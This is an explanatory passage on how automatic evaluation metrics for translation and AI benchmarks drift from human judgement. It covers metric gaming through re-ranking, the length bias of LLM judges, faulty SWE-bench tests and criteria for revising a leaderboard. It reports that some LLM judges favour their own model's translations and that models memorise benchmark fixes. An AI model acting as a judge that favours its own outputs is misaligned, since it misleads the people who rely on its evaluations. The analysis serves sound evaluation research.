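| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 91.5 | 88.7 |

xCOMET puts Shy-hunyuan-MT first by a wide margin and Laniqo second, although people ranked Laniqo near the bottom. The GPT-4.1 judge puts Gemini first, as people did, and Laniqo far behind. But the judge is also biased towards GPT-4.1's own translations, which it ranks second and people ranked between 7th and 9th.

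Before any human ratings were available, the organisers had warned about re-ranking and added that some models had been optimised for the metrics in the preliminary ranking. They had combined several types of metric to limit the effect, but noted that the trained metrics correlate highly with each other and that some participants had used GEMBA for training.

The automatic ranking determined which systems people would rate. The eight highest-ranked small open systems qualified first, and the highest-ranked of the rest filled the remaining places. For every other system, the automatic rank became the official result. A good system that scored badly on the metrics could therefore miss the human evaluation that would have revealed the mistake.

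### What the 2026 ratings add

WMT26 planned to release no preliminary automatic ranking and to have people rate all the systems except obviously broken ones, so the comparison can't be repeated exactly. But one entry amounts to a large re-ranking experiment. To build substitute references, *In the Blind* used seven models to produce up to 26 translations of each document, and a program selected one, mainly by its MetricX score. People then rated the selected translations alongside the other entries.

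Where the program had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the result was within about 2 points of the six strongest systems on the same texts. Where it had kept one by a smaller open model, most of them specialised in translation, the result was 14 to 17 points worse than all six. The texts themselves were no harder, because Gemini's own entry scored almost the same on both groups. These are the figures for four of the seven models (for MetricX, lower is better):

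| Model | MetricX, all its translations | Human score, selected translations |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |

The selected HY-MT1.5 translations had an average MetricX score of 2.60, far better than the 5.40 for all its translations, yet people gave them the lowest scores in the table. We would expect this if the program had mostly selected translations that MetricX overrated.

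The WMT26 ratings confirm that choosing outputs by a metric can raise the score without producing translations that people like. They don't prove that training on the metric caused the problem, although the team says the models may have been tuned on related metrics. Annotators also judged whether translations followed special instructions. TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 ran with their own standard prompts, so their translations may not have followed instructions that MetricX did not check.

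The same problem could now affect LLM judges. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose among candidate translations for their WMT26 entry, one of the six strong systems in the comparison above. The top official entry in that year's metrics contest used Gemini 3.6 Flash. A leaderboard that adopted this metric would score some systems with a model closely related to the one that picked their outputs.

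### New kinds of models

A metric can also fail when nobody has tried to raise its scores. BLEU had this problem with rule-based translation programs, which use dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. Statistical systems learn phrases from human translations, so their output tends to share wording with a human reference. A rule-based program may express the same meaning in different words, which don't raise its BLEU score. According to *Correlation of Automatic and Manual Metrics*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn found in 2006 that BLEU correlated less well with human judgements when the comparison mixed the two types. A 2003 study had already found strong correlations only among systems of a similar type.

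This kind of failure appears as a group of related models that all lie on the same side of the line in a plot of metric scores against human ratings. The metric may still rank the models within the group correctly.

GenEval, a 2023 benchmark for image generation, gives models prompts that specify objects, colours, numbers and positions, and a program built around an object detector checks whether each image matches its prompt. In December 2025 Kamath and colleagues introduced a successor, GenEval 2, and reported that the original's scores had agreed well with human judgement at release but had drifted from it as the images changed and the checking program stayed the same. For current models, the scores differed from human judgement by as much as 17.7 percentage points.

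The 17.7 points are the largest error, not the average, but a smaller error would still matter when the best models score close to the maximum. If two models succeed on 94% and 96% of prompts, a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of the first model's good images and 10% of the second's will reverse their order. GenEval 2 uses harder prompts and scores each element of the image separately. Its developers argue that this makes the metric less likely to drift, but only human ratings of future models can confirm that.

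Translation metrics trained on older human ratings seem to be becoming less reliable. In the WMT26 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, xCOMET-XXL had a model-level agreement of 0.822 with people, compared with 0.890 for the much simpler chrF. New kinds of models may have contributed, and so may the popular practice of training models to score well on xCOMET.

### A known bias that can be modelled

If a metric's error depends on something measurable, researchers can estimate the effect and remove it. AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, uses an LLM judge to compare each of a model's answers with a baseline model's answer, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. The judge favours long answers, so asking one model to be wordy rather than concise could raise its score from 22.9% to 64.3%.

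In 2024 Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the prompt and the difference in length between the answers. They then used it to predict the score each model would have if the answers were equally long. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, so its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and its longer answers add 0.80 to the log-odds. Subtracting the effect of length gives 0.41 − 0.80 = −0.39, which corresponds to a corrected score of 40%.

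The length correction raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. It also narrowed the range of win rates between the concise and wordy versions to 41.9% to 51.6%, which is perhaps stronger evidence because it directly tests the effect of length on the score. However, some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and the correction may remove part of that advantage too. It also doesn't correct for other features that a judge may overvalue, such as headings and lists.

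Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, estimate a different bias, the tendency to overrate machine-written text compared with human text. Their model of a metric's score for one output is

score = β₀ × machine + β₁ × human rating + γ + error

where "machine" is 1 for a machine-written text and 0 for a human one, and γ captures the difficulty of the input. If β₀ is positive, the metric gives machine texts higher scores than human texts that people rated equally good. They found this for most metrics in translation, summarisation and image captioning, especially for those based on shared words. The same regression could test for other biases, for instance by replacing "machine" with "re-ranks its outputs".

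### Faulty scoring

Sometimes a metric works as designed, but its answer key is wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that METR's maintainers had found too lenient. OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a particular implementation, and others checked for features that the problem description did not mention.

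Because OpenAI picked problems that models failed, we can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. But the faulty problems still number about 82, or 16% of the 500, so a model that wrote correct code every time could fail about one problem in six. This hardly affected comparisons between models when most scored below 50%. By early 2026 the best scores were around 80%, so faulty problems may have made up most of the remaining room for improvement.

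OpenAI also found that, for some tasks, leading models could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem. A model that has memorized the fix can produce the implementation that the strict tests require, while an equally skilled programmer who has never seen the fix would have to guess it. Passing these tests is therefore better evidence of memorization than of programming skill.

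*REBEAL* (2026) deliberately put errors into reference translations, which serve as the answer key in translation, and ranked nine systems with the clean and the damaged versions. For five of seven types of error, at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. Swapping the names of people, places or other entities reversed 8 pairs for chrF and BERTScore, but only 2 or 3 for xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL. When the references were in the wrong language, chrF hardly changed but the trained metrics shifted.

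References can also favour one system. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the references in *In the Blind* and scored highest on chrF against them, although people ranked it eighth. High overall agreement with human rankings can hide this bias. On texts that also had a human translation, chrF ordered 30 systems about as well with these references (a Kendall coefficient of 0.83) as with the human ones (0.82).

Faulty scoring is the easiest problem to prove, because a reader can check a single case. Reviewing a random sample of the items the metric fails will reveal tests that are too strict, and reviewing a sample of passes will reveal tests that are too lenient. An audit that covers only failures, as OpenAI's did, will miss the lenient tests.

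### Warnings and grounds for revision

A surprising rank is a reason to investigate, but surprising ranks are common even when a metric works. If a metric has a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings over 20 models, we should expect it to order about 27 of the 190 pairs of models wrongly. Range restriction also lowers the correlation for any metric when the models are closely matched, so a low correlation among such models does not prove that the metric is at fault.

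*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports a warning sign in the rankings from its metric, which checks each translation for errors in several passes. Machine translations corrected by people had the best average rank of all entries, 1.3, while translations people had written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. According to the paper, the metric may be correctly ranking polished translations above first drafts, but only human ratings can settle the question.

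The later human ratings support the more worrying explanation, that the metric undervalues human writing. According to *In the Blind*, translations written from scratch came first overall, while corrected ones came second or eighth depending on how the scores are averaged. But the two kinds of human translation covered only some of the language pairs, and the overall ranking combines pairs of unequal difficulty. Confirming the explanation would require comparing both kinds on the same texts, using both human ratings and the metric.

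To justify a revision, a gap between the metric's scores and human scores should be larger than the noise in the ratings and the metric's normal errors would produce, and it should appear again in new data. Suppose we convert a metric to the human scale, and its error for a typical model has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the human average for each model has a standard error of 1.5 points, the gaps have a standard deviation of √(4² + 1.5²), or about 4.3 points. If the metric overrates a new system by 6 points, the gap is only 1.4 standard deviations, and about one model in six would show a gap at least that large in one direction or the other.

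If five unrelated systems all re-rank their outputs and the metric overrates them by an average of 6 points, this is much stronger evidence of bias than a 6-point gap for one system. With a standard deviation of 4.3 points for a single system, the standard error of the average is 4.3/√5, or 1.9 points, so the gap is more than three standard errors. Researchers should choose which group to test before they see the ratings, because if they compare enough groups, they will find one that the metric seems to overrate just by chance. They should then repeat the test with new texts and different raters.

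The WMT25 case comes close to meeting this standard. The organisers had named the suspected bias in advance. Shy-hunyuan-MT fell below first place in many language pairs with different annotators. Kocmi and colleagues saw similar falls for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics for training or re-ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT's falls across language pairs would have been weaker evidence on their own, since a bias towards one system is likely to appear in every pair.

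### Recalibrating, replacing or retiring

The right response depends on whether the error is predictable and whether the test items are still sound:

| Response | When it is suitable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate: correct the scores or change how people read them | The error depends on something measurable and is stable | The correction may remove real differences in quality |
| Replace: score the same items with a new metric | The error varies between models in ways that no simple correction captures | Old scores are no longer comparable |
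| Retire: stop using the benchmark | The items are faulty, leaked or too easy | The record of progress ends |

Recalibration is the revision that takes the least work. If a metric overstates every model's score by 10 points, subtracting 10 is enough. AlpacaEval needed a correction that varies with answer length, but its prompts, judge and existing answers could all be reused.

Re-ranking is much harder to correct for. In the earlier example, a system gains 3.8 points on the metric by choosing between two translations and 9.5 by choosing among eight. The organisers would have to know how many candidates each team had generated and which metric it had used to choose among them. Subtracting the same amount from every system that re-ranks would penalise teams that generated few candidates too heavily.

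Replacing a metric makes more sense when it no longer tracks human judgements well, and several developers of translation models have done so. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to judge accuracy and fluency instead of xCOMET or MetricX. The model's developers cite earlier research and their internal evaluation as evidence that the older metrics no longer correlate well with human judgements.

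*Hy-MT3* also introduces a new metric, TransRubric, in which an LLM judge marks errors by type and severity before it gives a score. The team tested it on the WMT26 ratings using Gemini 3.6 Flash and no references, but compared translation models using a version that averages scores from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5 and usually has references. The good WMT26 result is therefore weak evidence for the scores in the report's own tables. There, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning switched on ranks first on TransRubric but only fourth according to a second LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The difference may be chance, or the judge may favour its own translations.

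SWE-bench Verified should be retired. OpenAI could have repaired the faulty tests it found, but no new scoring method can undo the models' exposure to the problems in training. If faulty tests were the only flaw, repairing or removing the bad items would be enough, provided that someone also checked the items the audit left out. An old benchmark may still be useful for comparing weak models, or for checking that a new version of a model has not become much worse.

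### Choosing a replacement

Correctly ranking the models that revealed an old metric's flaw is weak evidence that a new metric is better. Suppose a leaderboard wrongly ranks model A above model B, and the organisers look for a metric that puts B first. A metric unrelated to quality has an even chance of doing so, so about ten out of 20 such metrics would correct the mistake.

A significance test doesn't solve the problem if researchers apply it to many candidates. If each useless metric has a 5% chance of passing, and the 20 candidates are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

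1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If researchers test 20 useless, independent metrics on ten models, the best one will have a correlation with human ratings of about 0.6 on average. Real candidates are often variants of one prompt, so they are not independent, and the chance that at least one passes by luck is lower. But twenty prompts and three measures of agreement make 60 ways to pass, and papers don't always state how many combinations the researchers tried.

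One remedy is to test each candidate metric more strictly. Dividing the 5% threshold by the 20 candidates gives 0.25%, which keeps the total chance of a false pass just below 5%. With ten models, this raises the correlation needed in a one-sided test from 0.55 to 0.80, so many good metrics would fail.

Testing on held-out models is a better remedy. Researchers choose the most promising candidate using one set of models, then test only that candidate on models that played no part in the choice. If all 20 candidates are useless, the chance that one passes both stages is 0.64 × 0.05, or about 3%. The held-out models need to come from other developers, since a new version of a model from the first set would share the earlier version's biases.

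The old metric needs the same second test as the new one. Researchers rejected it because of its worst results, some of which were probably due to chance, so it may well perform a little better on new models. Comparing the old metric's worst year with the new metric's best would exaggerate the improvement.

*In the Blind* compared three metrics on the WMT25 ratings and chose MetricX, whose average Kendall coefficient with the human ranking of systems was 0.29, against 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET. It also tested combinations of the metrics by repeatedly fitting the weights on six language pairs and checking them on the seventh. This could show whether the weights worked for another language pair, but not whether they worked for new systems, because the same 37 systems appeared every time.

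The next year's candidate translations came from other models, including TranslateGemma, whose translations got the best MetricX scores but poor human ratings. On text-only documents, MetricX's correlation with human scores for the selected translations was 0.07. Range restriction explains some of this drop, because the program had selected only translations with good scores. The gap of 14 to 17 points on the same texts is harder to explain this way.

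### Versions, new ratings and changing leaderboards

When a metric changes, its name should change too. The WMT organisers called their automatic ranking AutoRank in both 2024 and 2025, but they changed its metrics and how they combined them. A system's AutoRanks from those two years are therefore different measures. For an LLM judge, the version label should include the exact model, prompt and settings, since a provider can update a model without changing its public name.

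If the organisers have kept every model's outputs, they can rescore them with the revised metric and continue the record of progress. They should publish the old scores beside the new ones for at least one round, so that readers can see which changes in rank come from the models and which from the metric.

Regular human ratings reveal problems that nobody suspected. WMT collects them every year, and WMT26 compared metrics with new human scores for the texts from its translation contest. Each round should include some outputs that people rated in the previous one. If raters now score those outputs 5 points lower, the raters or their standards have changed. If scores for these outputs are stable but the metric has begun to overrate new models, the metric is at fault.

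Keeping the test items secret can slow the decline. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, with private test items and a continuously updated public leaderboard. Three LLM judges from different providers score the translations. The team checked the judges against professional annotators and measured how far each one favours its own provider's models. Secrecy makes it harder to train on the test, but it also makes the results somewhat harder to reproduce. Developers can still train models against the same judges using other texts, so the judges need new checks as models change.

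Kasai and colleagues let a leaderboard's metric change over time. On their *bidimensional leaderboard*, some researchers submit models and others submit metrics. The leaderboard ranks the metrics by their correlation with human ratings and ranks the models by whichever metric is currently best. When someone submits a better metric, the leaderboard uses it to rescore all the stored outputs, and it replaces the old one. They designed it this way partly because researchers were slow to switch metrics on their own. In 2021, 68% of the machine translation papers at two leading conferences used only BLEU to evaluate their models.

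The leaderboard also builds a combined metric. A regression chooses three metrics and their weights. To test the combination, the program leaves out the human ratings for one model at a time, fits the weights on the others, and applies them to the model left out. This simulates scoring a new model that nobody has rated. Each combined metric gets a signature that records its components and version, so that others can reproduce a score after the leaderboard changes.

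By default, the design chooses metrics by their item-level correlation, pooled across inputs, because there are too few models for a precise comparison at model level. This is a weakness because a metric can do well on this measure by detecting difficult inputs, as the source-only sentinel showed, and may still rank models badly. The organisers could instead require a minimum agreement at model level before a metric is eligible.

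When many metrics are submitted, the best one owes part of its lead to luck. If the leaderboard switches metrics whenever a new one is slightly ahead, the models' ranks will change for no good reason. *Hy-MT3* reports an average agreement of 0.832 for TransRubric on the WMT26 data, compared with 0.830 for the best official entry, which used the same language model. If the leaderboard required no minimum margin, that lead of 0.002 would be enough to change its metric. It would be safer to switch only at fixed dates, and only if the new metric is clearly better on human ratings collected after its submission.

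The scheme works only if people keep rating new models. If they rate only the original models, the leaderboard will keep selecting the metric that best matches their ratings of those models, even if newer models are very different.
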